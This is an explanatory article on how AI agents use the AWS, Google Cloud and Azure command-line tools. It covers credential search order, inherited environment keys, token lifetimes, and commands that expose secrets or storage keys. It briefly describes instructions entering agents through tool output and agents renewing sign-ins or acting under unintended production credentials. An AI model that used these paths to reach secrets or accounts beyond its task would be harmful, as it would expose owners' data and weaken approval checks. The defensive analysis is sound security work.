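# AI agents and the AWS, Google Cloud and Azure command-line tools: access, credential misuse and guards

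## What the cloud command-line tools do and how an agent runs them

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computing resources, such as servers, databases and file storage, over the internet. Customers pay for what they use and give it up when the work ends. Many customers manage these resources on the provider's website, but each provider also publishes a cloud command-line interface (CLI), a program that users run by typing commands in a text window. The AWS program is `aws`, Google's is `gcloud` and Microsoft's is `az`.

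AI agents can also run these programs. An agent is a language model in a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it. Many agents, especially coding assistants, have shell access, so they can run commands on a computer as the user who started them. If that user has signed in to a cloud provider, the agent can usually reach the user's cloud account with no further setup, because a cloud CLI works the same way no matter who wrote the command.

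### What a cloud account holds

AWS describes its business as a collection of infrastructure services for computing, storage, databases and messaging between applications. The things a customer creates in those services are resources. Microsoft gives virtual machines, storage accounts, web apps, databases and virtual networks as examples. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a share of the provider's hardware. To its user it looks like an ordinary server.)

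Permissions are also stored in the account, and the providers treat them like any other resource. AWS's *How IAM works* lists a virtual machine, a storage bucket and a user of the account as examples of resources. Microsoft likewise counts a role assignment, the record that gives someone access, as a resource attached to another resource. A customer can therefore create a new administrator with the same tool used to create a new server, by sending a different request.

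Each provider groups resources in a container and ties access rules and costs to it. AWS calls the container an account, Google Cloud a project and Azure a subscription. These are only roughly equivalent, since an AWS account contains its own users, while the identities of people who work in a Google Cloud project or an Azure subscription exist outside it. Azure also divides a subscription into resource groups. Each resource can belong to only one group, and deleting a group deletes everything in it. Larger organisations keep many containers, often one for testing and another for the systems their customers use, so it is important that a command reaches the right one.

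### Who may do what

Identity and access management (IAM) controls which principals may do what to which resources. A principal is the user, role or service account making a request. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person. A credential is a key, token or certificate that proves the principal's identity to the provider. A permission is the right to perform one kind of action, such as listing virtual machines or deleting a storage bucket.

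"Role" means something different in AWS than in Google Cloud and Azure. In AWS, a role is a principal that a user or program takes on for a limited time to act with the role's permissions. In Google Cloud and Azure, a role is a named set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal.

The audit log is the provider's record of requests. It is called CloudTrail on AWS, Cloud Audit Logs on Google Cloud and the Activity Log on Azure.

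According to AWS, its IAM system evaluates each request using the action, the resource, the principal, data about the resource, and environment data (the network address, the time, and the user agent, which is text the sending program uses to identify itself). IAM denies every request by default, though the account's root user, the identity that opened the account, is generally exempt. A policy can allow an action, but a policy that explicitly denies it overrides any that allow it. In Azure, a central service called Resource Manager receives the requests from every Azure tool and, according to Microsoft, authenticates and authorises each one before passing it to the service concerned.

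None of these checks establishes whether a person or a model wrote the request. The user agent is the closest indication, but it describes the sending program, which supplies the text itself. The provider checks the principal's permissions, so an agent that runs commands with a developer's credential can delete a database if the developer can.

### From a typed command to a request

Every action on a cloud account, whether it starts on the website or in a terminal, becomes a request to the provider's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. AWS describes its command-line interface (CLI) as direct access to these public APIs. It makes the website's functions for managing infrastructure available in the API and the CLI at launch or within 180 days. In Azure, new functions may appear in the API first and on the website within 180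 days.

When a user types a command, the CLI splits it into a service, an operation and some options. It takes missing values, such as the default project or region, from saved settings and then looks for a credential. The rules for finding one differ between the three tools. Next, the CLI builds the request and attaches proof of identity. `aws` signs the request with a secret key, while `gcloud` and `az` attach a short-lived access token. The provider checks the request and sends back structured data, which the CLI prints.

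Listing the virtual machines is a convenient example, because all three tools can do it in one line.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | account | project | subscription |
| Typed command | `aws ec2 describe-instances` | `gcloud compute instances list` | `az vm list` |
| Request to the API | the action `DescribeInstances` | GET `/compute/v1/projects/PROJECT/aggregated/instances` | GET `/subscriptions/SUBSCRIPTION/providers/Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines` |
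| Permission needed | `ec2:DescribeInstances` | `compute.instances.list` | `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/read` |
| Machines covered by default | one region of the account | all zones of the project | the whole subscription |

EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud) is AWS's service for virtual machines, and GET is the web method for fetching something. Google Cloud's *Get a list of VMs* shows the Google Cloud command and request side by side. Santhanam (2024) gives the Azure listing request in an answer on Microsoft's forum. Microsoft's *Virtual Machines*, the official reference for reading a single machine, gives the same kind of path with the resource group and the machine's name added. A client creates or updates an Azure machine by sending a PUT request, the web method for storing something, to a path of that form. In the API, then, the requests to look at a machine and to rebuild it can differ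 by little more than the method and the data sent.

The Google Cloud request includes the project in its path, and the Azure request includes the subscription. The AWS request doesn't include an account, so AWS determines it from the credential. An `aws` command with the wrong credential therefore runs in the wrong account. A `gcloud` or `az` command can go to the wrong project or subscription even with the right credential, because of a forgotten default. Both tools have an option to set the project or subscription for a single command. Google Cloud's *gcloud compute instances list* also documents an `--account` option, which changes the identity used for the command.

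A single command can send more than one request. Google Cloud splits some long lists into pages, which the tool fetches in turn. In Azure, the option `-d` adds each machine's public address and power state to the list, and Microsoft's *az vm* warns that the command will then run slowly, since the tool has to look up the extra details. AWS adds higher-level commands for services with complicated APIs. One of these, `aws s3 sync`, copies a whole folder to or from storage and can send thousands of requests. Adding `--log-http` to a `gcloud` command or `--debug` to an `az` command shows the traffic.

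The `az vm` group contains `list` and `show`, along with `create`, `delete`, `open-port` (which admits traffic from outside) and `run-command invoke` (which runs a command inside the virtual machine). All of these commands use the same program and sign-in, and whether a given one succeeds depends on the principal's permissions.

### The agent's command loop

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents such as OpenClaw and Nanobot, which people install on their own computers and direct in ordinary language. It describes the code around the model as a pipeline in which one component assembles the model's input, another parses the model's reply, and another turns the reply into an operation, for instance by building a shell command.

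Suppose a user asks such an agent which test machines are still running in Azure. The surrounding program sends the model this question and a description of the available tools, one of which runs shell commands. The model replies with a request to use that tool to run `az vm list -d -o table`. The program extracts the command and may pass it through a command guard, which is software that allows a command, blocks it or holds it for approval. Unless the guard stops the command, the program runs it in the shell. `az` finds the user's credential, sends the request to Azure and prints a table of machines. The program adds the printed text to the model's input. The model may then request another command, for example to get more detail on one machine or to shut it down. The loop runs until the model answers without requesting another command.

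In this exchange, the model only produces text and has no connection to Azure. It does not need to see the credential, because `az` loads it after the model has written the command. Keeping keys out of the model's input is sensible because it prevents the model from repeating them, but it does not limit what the agent can do in the account.

Whatever the command prints becomes input for the model's next choice, including machine names, labels and descriptions that somebody else may have written. Zhang and colleagues point out that the prompt mixes the user's goals with retrieved documents, stored memory and tool output, and that instructions can enter through any of these. If Azure rejects a request, `az` prints an error, and the model can stop, ask the user, or try another command.

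The agents in their study run with the full privileges of the user who launches them, and so does every component of the pipeline, so no inner boundary contains a fault in the parser or the approval step. The researchers collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of one agent, OpenClaw, though this count is little guide to how often other agents fail. The point about privileges applies more widely, because operating systems normally let a program read the files and run the tools of the user who started it.

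A person at a terminal works in much the same way, typing a command, reading the output and typing another, but more slowly. AWS warns on its security blog that an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds. It adds that developers often have broad permissions because they are expected to use their own judgement. An agent using a developer's credential has the same permissions but isn't restrained by the developer's judgement.

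### Three routes to the same account

Running the CLI in a shell is the most direct way for an agent to reach a cloud account, and it needs the least setup. An agent can also use an MCP server, a program that offers it tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for agent tools. The agent sends the server the name of a tool and some values, and the server makes the API request. The server may run on the developer's computer, or the provider may operate it. AWS notes that the server needs credentials to do anything in either case. For a coding assistant, the developer usually chooses them in a settings file. The requests a server allows depend on its design, which varies by provider.

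The remaining route is through other programs on the same computer. Terraform, a well-known example, reads a written description of the infrastructure somebody wants, then creates, changes or deletes resources until the account matches. An agent can edit the description and start Terraform without typing any `aws` or `az` commands. It can also write a Python script that calls the API through one of the provider's libraries, such as boto3 for AWS. These programs can generally use the CLI's sign-in. Google Cloud is a partial exception, because its libraries look for Application Default Credentials, which a user sets up separately from the `gcloud` sign-in. A script and a `gcloud` command on the same laptop may therefore act as different principals.

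An agent with shell access tends to have all of these routes at once, and a rule for one can leave the others open. AWS gives the example of its managed MCP servers, which mark the requests they send. A customer can write a policy that denies any marked request to delete stored files. The policy blocks deletions made through the server but not those made by running `aws s3 rm` in the shell, because those requests reach AWS without the mark. Both attempts fail if the principal has no permission to delete files. AWS recommends MCP servers over direct access where possible, and suggests removing shell access from agents that don't otherwise need it.

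The same post includes a sample CloudTrail record of a request made through a managed MCP server. The principal in the record is the developer's role, and a separate field contains the server's name. A CLI request would show the same role without the server's name.

Agents that run on a company's servers have less need to use a person's sign-in than agents on a developer's laptop. On AWS's hosting service for agents, the operator assigns each one a role during setup, and the agent can use that role instead. The operator has to choose the role, but it can still be too broad.

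On a laptop, an agent often has these routes together. AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* describes a set-up, offered to a limited number of customers in September 2026, that connects the coding tool to the customer's credentials and has it install the AWS MCP server. Access lasts 12 hours and one command renews it, but after 90 days the user has to approve it again in a browser. AWS holds the customer responsible for anything the tool does on their behalf and for the charges on whatever it creates.

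## How a command finds its credential

The credential the CLI finds for a command determines which principal makes the request and, on AWS, which account it reaches. Each of the three tools searches for a credential differently and normally doesn't show the model which one it used.

### AWS: a search through ten places

`aws` goes through a fixed series of places until it finds a credential. AWS gives the order for the current version of the tool:

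1. Options in the command itself, such as `--profile`.
2. Environment variables, which are named values that a running program holds in memory, such as `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID`.
3. A role that the settings tell `aws` to take on.
4. A role that `aws` takes on by presenting a token from another identity system.
5. A sign-in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service for an organisation's staff.
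6. The credentials file, `~/.aws/credentials`.
7. An outside program that supplies a credential.
8. The configuration file, `~/.aws/config`.
9. A role attached to the container (a packaged program with its own isolated surroundings) in which `aws` is running.
10. A role attached to the virtual machine.

The two files can hold several profiles, which are named groups of settings. One might lead to a test account and another to production. `aws` uses the profile named `default` unless the user picks another with `--profile` or the variable `AWS_PROFILE`. An agent can use the same options, so it can choose any profile on the laptop.

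AWS introduced another method, `aws login`, in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). The developer signs in through the browser with the identity they use on AWS's website, and `aws` saves temporary credentials in the folder `~/.aws/login/cache`. AWS now recommends this method first, although it is not a separate step among the ten. The root user can also sign in this way without any extra permission. An agent on the same machine could then act as the root user, whom IAM's rules generally don't restrict.

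Even after a successful login, `aws` may use other credentials. Simplified Guide, a third-party manual, warns that existing environment variables or entries in the credentials file can override the login session. An article on AWS re:Post, AWS's community site, describes the same kind of problem, in which a command runs under a role the user didn't intend.

The last two steps need no sign-in. A virtual machine with an attached role can fetch temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that programs on the machine can query. An agent on that machine gets the machine's role if `aws` finds no credentials earlier in the list. According to AWS's *Environment variables to configure the Amazon CLI*, setting `AWS_EC2_METADATA_DISABLED` to true stops `aws` from querying the service.

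### Google Cloud: two separate sets of credentials

According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate for the gcloud CLI*, `gcloud` first looks for an access token in an environment variable, then for a file containing a token, then for a credential file such as a service account key. If it finds none of these, it uses the active account, normally the one the user signed in with through `gcloud auth login`. On a Google Cloud virtual machine, `gcloud` can use the attached service account without a login.

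In the second stage, `gcloud` checks whether the user has asked it to impersonate a service account. In impersonation, a principal obtains a token for a service account and acts with that account's permissions. This requires the `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` permission. A user can request impersonation for one command with an option, or for all later commands with an environment variable or a saved setting. With the saved setting, an agent that starts weeks later will still run its commands as the service account.

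`gcloud auth list` shows the stored accounts and puts a star beside the active one, but a command may use a different credential. The list leaves out tokens, credential files and impersonation settings that override the active account. Google Cloud tells users to find these by inspecting the environment variables and running `gcloud config list`.

Programs that use Google's libraries search for credentials separately from `gcloud`, using Application Default Credentials (ADC). They check the variable `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS`, which gives the location of a credential file, then the file that `gcloud auth application-default login` creates, and finally the attached service account. *Google Cloud Application default credentials vs your personal gcloud credentials* (2020) shows the error that results when a developer assumes that a `gcloud` login also covers these programs. Signing out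 of `gcloud` leaves the ADC file in place, so a Python script that an agent writes may keep working after `gcloud` commands stop working.

### Azure: one stored sign-in

`az` relies on an earlier sign-in rather than a long search order. After a user runs `az login`, the tool stores an access token and a refresh token. It can exchange the refresh token for new access tokens, according to Microsoft's *Authenticate to Azure using Azure CLI*.

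Programs can use a secret or a certificate to sign in as a service principal, Azure's identity for an application. Microsoft recommends this for scripts because an administrator can give the service principal only the permissions the script needs. A managed identity is a variant in which Azure manages the secret. On a virtual machine that has a managed identity, `az login --identity` signs in with it, and Microsoft says the tool then obtains and uses the tokens automatically.

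Microsoft requires people to confirm an Azure sign-in with a second factor, such as a code on a phone. The rule doesn't apply to service principals or managed identities. It also does little to restrain an agent that starts after the user has signed in, because `az` has already stored the user's tokens.

Those tokens are in a cache file, which Microsoft says is encrypted on Windows and plain text on Linux and macOS. The file is called `msal_token_cache.json` and is shared between `az` and Azure's libraries, according to *default_msal_token_cache*, the manual page of a software package for Azure. Encryption helps if somebody copies the file to another computer, but it makes little difference to an agent, which can run `az` as the same user and have it decrypt the cache.

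Azure's libraries can also get a token by running `az account get-access-token` in the background. A script that uses this method acts as the principal signed in to `az`.

### Why the agent needs no login

When one program starts another, the operating system normally gives the new program a copy of the first one's environment variables. When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the agent gets the terminal's variables. It passes them to the shell it starts, and the shell passes them to `aws`. Each of these programs also runs as the same user, so it can read that user's credential files. The agent's makers therefore don't have to write any code for AWS, Google Cloud or Azure.

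Someone who can read a credential file may not need to log in. Google Cloud warns that the local Application Default Credentials (ADC) file contains the user's refresh token, and that any user with access to the file system can use it to get a valid access token.

Some agents can withhold environment variables from the commands they run. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) describes such a setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In `all` mode, commands start with every variable from the parent shell. In `core` mode, they start with a small set that includes the user's name and home folder, and in `none` mode, they start with no variables. Codex can also remove variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.

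This setting controls variables, not files. In `core` mode the shell still has the path to the home folder, where `aws` and `gcloud` keep their credentials. If a developer keeps an access key in a variable, the agent's `aws` commands would stop working, but if the developer signed in with `aws login`, they might still work. To remove access altogether, the developer also has to restrict the files and the machine's metadata service.

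### The credential for model calls

An agent may also need a cloud credential to reach its own model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send its model calls to Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that runs language models. *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?*, which Ori Nakar wrote for the security company Imperva in May 2026, traces what happens to the credential a developer supplies for this purpose.

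If a developer puts an AWS access key in the environment-variable section of Claude Code's settings file, Claude Code loads it at startup. Every subprocess (a program that Claude Code starts), including shell commands and MCP servers, then inherits the key. When the agent runs an `aws` command, AWS treats it as coming from the principal that owns the key, so the command can use any service that principal may use. Anthropic's documentation describes this inheritance, which applies even to variables with an empty value in the settings file.

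The AWS lookup order makes this more serious because environment variables come second, so the Bedrock key takes precedence over the developer's own login unless the command names a profile. The same `aws` command can therefore reach one account from the developer's terminal and another from the agent. In one of Imperva's examples, a developer on a test project has production credentials in the settings file and asks the agent to delete old test data. The approval prompt shows `aws s3 rm`, the right command for the task, but not which account it will affect, and the developer accepts.

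If the principal can only call models on Bedrock, an agent can do little else with the key. Imperva argues that many principals can do more, because developers reuse the key from their daily work or a colleague adds permissions during an emergency and forgets to remove them. Teams also share keys, so CloudTrail can't show which member made a request.

Imperva reports no incident and doesn't estimate how many developers have such a set-up. The inheritance is standard behaviour on Unix systems, but it's less clear how often the inherited credential is too powerful. AWS also says that developers often give agents administrator, shared or even production roles, but it gives no figures.

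Imperva considers a Bedrock API key, which works only for Bedrock, the most effective remedy. Anthropic states that Claude Code uses this key when it is present and skips the search for other AWS credentials. The credential for model calls then gives no access to the rest of the account. The developer's other credentials remain, though, so an `aws` command from the agent would still find the developer's own profile.

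Another approach is to name a profile in the settings file instead of storing a key there. *Configure Claude Code*, a guide from the New Jersey state government, has developers set `AWS_PROFILE` in a file inside each project so that Claude Code uses that project's account. This makes using the wrong account less likely, but the agent's shell commands inherit the profile and all of its permissions.

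### What travels over the network

An AWS request carries a signature, and the secret key stays on the user's computer. To make the signature, `aws` first assembles a text from the request's method, path, main headers and time, together with a fingerprint of its contents. It then computes

`signature = HMAC(k, text)`

where `k` is a key that `aws` derives from the secret key, the date, the region and the service. HMAC is a standard function whose output is practically impossible to produce without the key. The request also carries an access key ID, which is a public label for the secret key. AWS uses this to identify the principal, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

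Someone who copies a signed request can send it again, but changing any part the signature covers makes the request invalid. For example, they can't turn a request to list virtual machines into one to delete them. The copy also soon stops working, because AWS rejects requests whose timestamp is too far from its own clock.

Google Cloud and Azure requests normally carry a bearer token, which gives access to whoever holds it. The token travels in a header and doesn't depend on the rest of the request, so someone who copies a request to list virtual machines can use its token to delete them, if the principal has permission. However, according to Google, an access token may be bound to a certificate or an identity, depending on how the user signed in. The sender of a certificate-bound token must also prove that they hold the certificate's private key.

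Encryption hides both kinds of request from an ordinary eavesdropper on the network. A copy of a request is more likely to come from a debugging log or from a company proxy that decrypts traffic to inspect it.

AWS's advantage applies only to copied requests, because anyone who obtains the AWS secret key, along with the session token if the credentials are temporary, can sign any request that the principal is allowed to make. All three tools have commands that print a usable credential, because other programs sometimes need one. Google Cloud's documentation describes printing a token on one device to use it on another. When an agent runs such a command, the credential enters the model's input and possibly the agent's saved transcript.

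A Google token can also give access to data outside the cloud account. If the user signed in with the option `--enable-gdrive-access`, the token that `gcloud` prints can list and read the files in their Google Drive.

### How long the credentials last

| Credential | Lifetime | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| AWS long-term access key | no expiry | not needed |
| AWS credentials from `aws login` | 15 minutes | automatic, for up to 12 hours |
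| AWS access for a coding tool | 12 hours | `aws login`, with no action by the user for 90 days |
| Google Cloud user access token | one hour by default | automatic, until the session ends or the user revokes it |
| Google Cloud service account key | no expiry unless revoked | not needed |
| Azure user access token | a short period, shown when `az` prints the token | automatic, with the refresh token |

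AWS's *Login credentials provider* explains that the credentials `aws login` provides for signing requests expire after 15 minutes, and that the CLI replaces them using a refresh token in the same cache. The session lasts at most 12 hours, or less if the administrator has set a shorter session for the principal. After that, the user has to run `aws login` again and choose an identity in the browser.

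The set-up for coding tools is more permissive because, according to AWS, the browser window that `aws login` opens needs no action from the user until the 90 days are over. AWS also publishes sign-in instructions for agents. The copy in skills.sh's *signing-in-to-aws* tells the agent to ask for confirmation and then run `aws login` itself rather than have the user do it. In the coding-tool set-up, an agent that follows these instructions would need only a "yes" in the chat to gain another 12 hours. `aws` doesn't enforce the instruction to ask first.

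Organisations often have several time limits on credentials at once. NICHD BSPC's *Amazon Bedrock keys*, a guide from a bioinformatics group at the US National Institutes of Health, describes a single sign-on session of about eight hours and role credentials that last one hour. Tools built on AWS's libraries renew the role credentials automatically. A short-term Bedrock token can last 12 hours, but it stops working when the role credentials behind it expire, so it often lasts only about an hour.

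Expiry mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy of a credential. A thief with only a Google access token can use it for at most an hour by default, while one with a service account key can use it until somebody notices and revokes it. A stolen refresh token falls between the two, since it can be used to get new access tokens for as long as the provider accepts it.

Expiry has much less effect on an agent that is still running on the user's computer, because the CLI renews the credential for the agent just as it does for the user. Anthropic says its own app similarly checks the AWS credentials before each turn and silently obtains new ones when they are about to expire. Even 15 minutes is plenty of time for an agent to delete a database, and its changes remain after the credential expires. If it creates a long-term access key during a 12-hour session, that key does not expire.

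Users can also end access early. `aws logout` deletes the cached credentials from the computer. Google Cloud says that `gcloud auth revoke` also invalidates the credentials on Google's servers, which matters if someone has already copied them.

### One listing command from shell to audit log

Suppose a developer runs `aws login` in the morning and starts a coding agent from the same terminal. After lunch she asks the agent which test machines are running, and its model writes `aws ec2 describe-instances`.

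The agent's program starts a shell, which starts `aws`. The command specifies no profile, and the environment variables `aws` inherited include no access key, so it reads the default profile in `~/.aws/config`. That profile contains a region and a line recording the morning's login, which `aws` uses to find the cache folder. The credentials there are more than 15 minutes old, so `aws` uses the refresh token to get new ones.

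`aws` then builds a `DescribeInstances` request for that region, signs it and sends it. AWS uses the access key ID to identify the developer's principal and her account, and checks the request's signature and timestamp. IAM confirms that the principal has the `ec2:DescribeInstances` permission. EC2 returns the list, `aws` prints it, and the agent's program adds the text to the model's input. CloudTrail records the action, the time, the principal, the network address and the user agent. The record doesn't include the developer's question or where `aws` found the credential.

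Now suppose the agent is Claude Code and its settings file contains a production access key for Bedrock. The model writes the same command, and the approval prompt looks the same. But `aws` checks its environment variables before the morning's login, so it finds the production key there and uses it. If the key's principal has permission to list machines, the developer gets a list of production machines, and the record appears in the production account under the Bedrock principal. If she then asks the agent to shut down the idle ones, that command will also use the production key.

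## Why identity checks and listing commands are treated as low risk, and when they are not

The developer in the last example could have caught the mistake before shutting anything down by having the agent run `aws sts get-caller-identity` first. The output would have shown the production account's number and the Bedrock principal's name. This is an identity check, a command that reports which principal and account the CLI is using. A listing command, such as `aws ec2 describe-instances`, returns the names or settings of resources without changing them. Many people let an agent run both kinds without approval. That is usually sensible, but some commands that look just like them are much riskier.

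### The case for low risk

Identity checks and listing commands are treated as low risk because they change nothing in the cloud account. If an agent lists the wrong machines, no service stops and the developer can correct the mistake with another command, whereas a mistaken deletion may be impossible to undo.

Repeating an identity check or listing command also does no harm, because it only returns the information again. Repeating a request for a new machine may produce a second machine and a second bill. This difference matters because an agent may repeat a command after an unclear error, and other software repeats requests automatically. According to Microsoft's *What are the Azure MCP Server tools?*, for example, the company's MCP server for Azure retries a failed operation up to three times by default.

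Most of these commands also return no secret. Someone who learns an account number or a machine's name can't sign in with it.

An identity check takes one short command and can keep an agent from running the next one in the wrong account. AWS's *How can I troubleshoot access denied or unauthorized operation errors* also recommends `get-caller-identity` for finding out which identity is making a rejected request, and adds that the `--debug` option shows where `aws` found the credential. Without the check, an agent might respond to "access denied" by asking for broader permissions when the problem is that it's using the wrong profile.

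### What the four identity checks return

`gcloud` divides the job between two commands, one for the account and one for the project.

| Command | What it returns | Source of the answer | Cloud permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws sts get-caller-identity` | account number, principal's full name, unique ID | a signed request to AWS | none |
| `gcloud auth list` | stored accounts and which one is active | credentials stored on the computer | none |
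| `gcloud config list` | settings such as account, project and region | the active configuration on the computer | none |
| `az account show` | subscription, its state, tenant, user's name and type | the subscription list that `az` has saved | none |

The AWS command sends a request to the Security Token Service (STS), the part of AWS that issues temporary credentials. The reply gives the principal's full name as an Amazon Resource Name (ARN). In an example in AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, the user Alice appears as `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:user/Alice`. For a role, the ARN contains the role and session names, so a developer can see whether a command runs under her own user or under a role. AWS verifies the request's signature before it answers, so a successful reply also proves that the credential works.

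The other three commands don't prove this. `gcloud auth list` uses credentials the user obtained earlier, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud auth list*, so an account can stay on the list after an administrator removes all its permissions. `gcloud config list` prints the active configuration, a named set of properties stored in a folder on the user's computer, according to Google Cloud's *Managing gcloud CLI configurations*.

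`az` also works from saved information. *How Azure CLI Manages Your Access Tokens* (2019) explains that each `az` command is a separate program that quits when it finishes, so the tool has to keep its state on disk. Microsoft's *az account* documents a `--refresh` option that makes `az account list` fetch the current subscriptions from the server, but no such option for `az account show`. The word "Enabled" in the output of `az account show` can therefore be out of date.

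An agent can check whether a Google Cloud or Azure sign-in still works by running an ordinary listing command, which the provider has to authenticate. Printing an access token could also test the sign-in, but it would needlessly put a credential in the model's input.

### How long the answer stays true

An identity check shows the settings at the time it runs, and later commands may use different ones. On AWS, a check without `--profile` does not show which identity a later command will use if it specifies another profile. In Azure, `az account set` changes the active subscription, and a developer may run it in a second terminal between the agent's check and its next command.

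Google Cloud describes an easily missed case in which a tool such as direnv switches the `gcloud` configuration whenever a developer changes folders. If an agent checks the project in one folder and then deploys from another, the deployment can go to a different project from the one it checked.

An identity check also covers only the tool that runs it. Young points out in *What's the difference between az account show and Get-AzContext?* that `az` and Azure PowerShell, Microsoft's other command-line tool for Azure, keep separate settings. `az account show` may report the test subscription while a PowerShell script is set to use production.

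A command that changes something is safer if it names the profile, project or subscription explicitly, for instance with the `--subscription` option described in Microsoft's *How to manage Azure subscriptions with the Azure CLI*. Anyone who approves the command can then see its target, and a changed default can't redirect it.

### Why an AWS policy can't block the check

`get-caller-identity` is an exception to AWS's rule that an explicit denial overrides any permission. According to AWS's command reference, *get-caller-identity*, a principal can run the command even when an administrator has attached a policy that denies `sts:GetCallerIdentity`.

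AWS's stated reason is that a refusal would return the same information. When AWS rejects a request, the error message commonly includes the ARN of the principal that made it, and the ARN contains the account number. Blocking the identity check would hide nothing, because anyone with a working credential could learn both from a rejected request.

This makes the command a dependable test of whether a credential works. *Lots of people use aws s3 ls*, a note for AWS users, recommends it over the common practice of listing storage buckets, which requires a permission and so can fail even when the credential is valid. The note also includes a policy that blocks `aws s3 ls` from listing an organisation's buckets through the CLI but does not block the same request from other programs.

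The same property lets anyone who has found or stolen a key learn which account and principal it belongs to. The customer can't prevent this through IAM except by disabling the key. A command guard can stop an agent from running the check on one computer, but it can't stop someone from running it elsewhere with a copy of the key.

### Three questions for any command

When deciding whether an agent may run a command without approval, a user can ask whether the command changes anything, returns a secret, or reveals what else the principal could access.

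| Command | Changes anything? | Returns a secret? | Reveals further reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws sts get-caller-identity` | no | no | the account and principal |
| `gcloud auth list` | no | no | other accounts stored on the computer |
| `gcloud config list` | no | normally no | the default project |
| `az account show` | no | no | the subscription and tenant |
| `aws ec2 describe-instances` | no | normally no | machines in one region, their addresses and roles |
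| `gcloud compute instances list` | no | normally no | machines in all zones of the project |
| `az account set` | only a local setting | no | no |
| `aws lambda get-function-configuration` | no | yes, if a setting contains one | services that the function uses |
| `aws secretsmanager get-secret-value` | no | yes | whatever the secret opens |
| `gcloud auth print-access-token` | no | yes | whatever the token opens |
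| `az account get-access-token` | no | yes | whatever the token opens |
| `az storage account keys list` | no | yes | all data in the storage account |
| `az batch account keys renew` | yes | yes | the Batch account |

(A tenant is an organisation's own instance of Microsoft's identity service. Lambda is an AWS service that runs short programs, and Azure Batch runs large computing jobs.)

A command's name is a poor guide to its risk. A rule that lets an agent run any command with "get" or "list" in its name would allow `get-caller-identity` and `gcloud compute instances list`, but also `get-secret-value` and `az storage account keys list`, which can expose passwords and keys. Despite its name, `az account set` changes nothing in Azure, but it still deserves attention because it selects the subscription that later commands use by default.

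The HTTP method behind a command doesn't show whether it is low risk either. AWS's example of the identity check uses POST, a method for submitting data to a service. According to Microsoft's *Storage Accounts*, Azure also uses POST for listing storage keys. A filter that allowed GET requests and blocked POST would therefore stop the harmless identity check along with the dangerous key listing.

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server has separate labels for tools that don't change the state of their environment ("Read only") and tools whose responses might include credentials or keys ("Secret"). A tool can have both. Another label, "Idempotent", means that repeating a call has no additional effect. An idempotent tool isn't necessarily safe, since the first call could delete a database even if repeating it does nothing more.

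None of Microsoft's labels covers the third question. It would be hard to turn into a yes-or-no label, since people run listing commands to find out what is there. It helps in judging how much an agent or an intruder could learn with a particular credential. A list of three test machines reveals little, but a list of every machine in a company's production account could help someone plan an attack.

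### Reads that return secrets

A secret-returning read is a command that returns a password, key or token without changing anything. The clearest examples are the commands that read from secret managers, the services where customers store these values. They are `aws secretsmanager get-secret-value` on AWS, `gcloud secrets versions access` on Google Cloud and `az keyvault secret show` on Azure.

A developer may have a good reason to run one of these commands, but it is riskier when an agent does because the output can go to the model. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* warns that an agent with shell access can receive the plain text of a secret in the model's input. The value can then leak into the conversation history, logs or later tool calls. AWS offers a hook that blocks agents from reading secrets this way, but calls it a best-effort defence.

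A leaked secret can still be usable after the agent's session ends. If the secret is the password to a customer database, anyone who later reads the transcript may be able to use it, provided they can reach the database. Deleting the transcript doesn't help if somebody has already copied the password, so the owner has to change it.

Commands that print access tokens carry a similar risk for a shorter time. Microsoft says that a token from `az account get-access-token` is valid for 5 to 60 minutes. Until it expires, any program that has it can use it. By default the token is for managing Azure resources, but an option makes the command return one for Microsoft Graph, the API for an organisation's users, groups and Microsoft 365 data.

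Commands that read settings are harder to judge, because the risk depends on what somebody has stored there. Developers sometimes put a database password in the environment variables of a Lambda function, and `aws lambda get-function-configuration` returns those variables along with the function's memory size and time limit. Even an identity check can reveal a password, because `gcloud config list` prints the one for a network proxy if the configuration holds it.

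A request that could expose a credential can sound ordinary. Microsoft's page about the Azure MCP Server suggests that users ask it for the value of the `ConnectionString` key in an app's configuration, alongside "Show me all my resource groups". A connection string contains the information a program needs to reach a service, often including a credential. Microsoft's *Get storage account configuration information* says that a storage account's connection string can authorise access with the account's keys. The MCP server page lists connection strings among the sensitive data that should trigger a request for confirmation.

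Some reference pages for `az` warn about secrets. Microsoft's *az batch account keys* says that the output of the `renew` command includes secrets and tells users to keep them out of source control and logs. An agent's saved transcript is also a log, though a developer may not think of it as one.

### Azure key listing and the Reader role

`az storage account keys list` probably has the most misleading name in the table, because it returns the values of a storage account's access keys, not just their names. Each account has two keys, and either of them works. According to Microsoft's *Best practices regarding Azure Storage Keys, Azure Functions* (2023), these keys give full access to the account's configuration and all of its data. The command itself changes nothing, but the keys it returns can be used to change or delete every file in the account.

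Azure treats listing a storage account's keys as an action rather than an ordinary read. Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys* says that a user must be the Service Administrator or have a role that includes the permission `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/listkeys/action`. Azure's general Reader role covers permissions that end in `/read`, not `/action`, so a principal with only that role can see that a storage account exists but can't list its keys. According to Orca Security, a cloud security company, the role shows essentially everything inside a subscription, but a user who tries to open the stored data gets an error because the role doesn't include permission to list keys.

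Other roles include the permission, sometimes where an administrator wouldn't expect it:

| Azure role | Can it list storage keys? |
|---|---|
| Reader | no |
| Storage Blob Data Reader | no, but it can read stored files directly |
| Contributor | yes |
| Virtual Machine Contributor | yes |
| User Access Administrator | it can give itself any permission |

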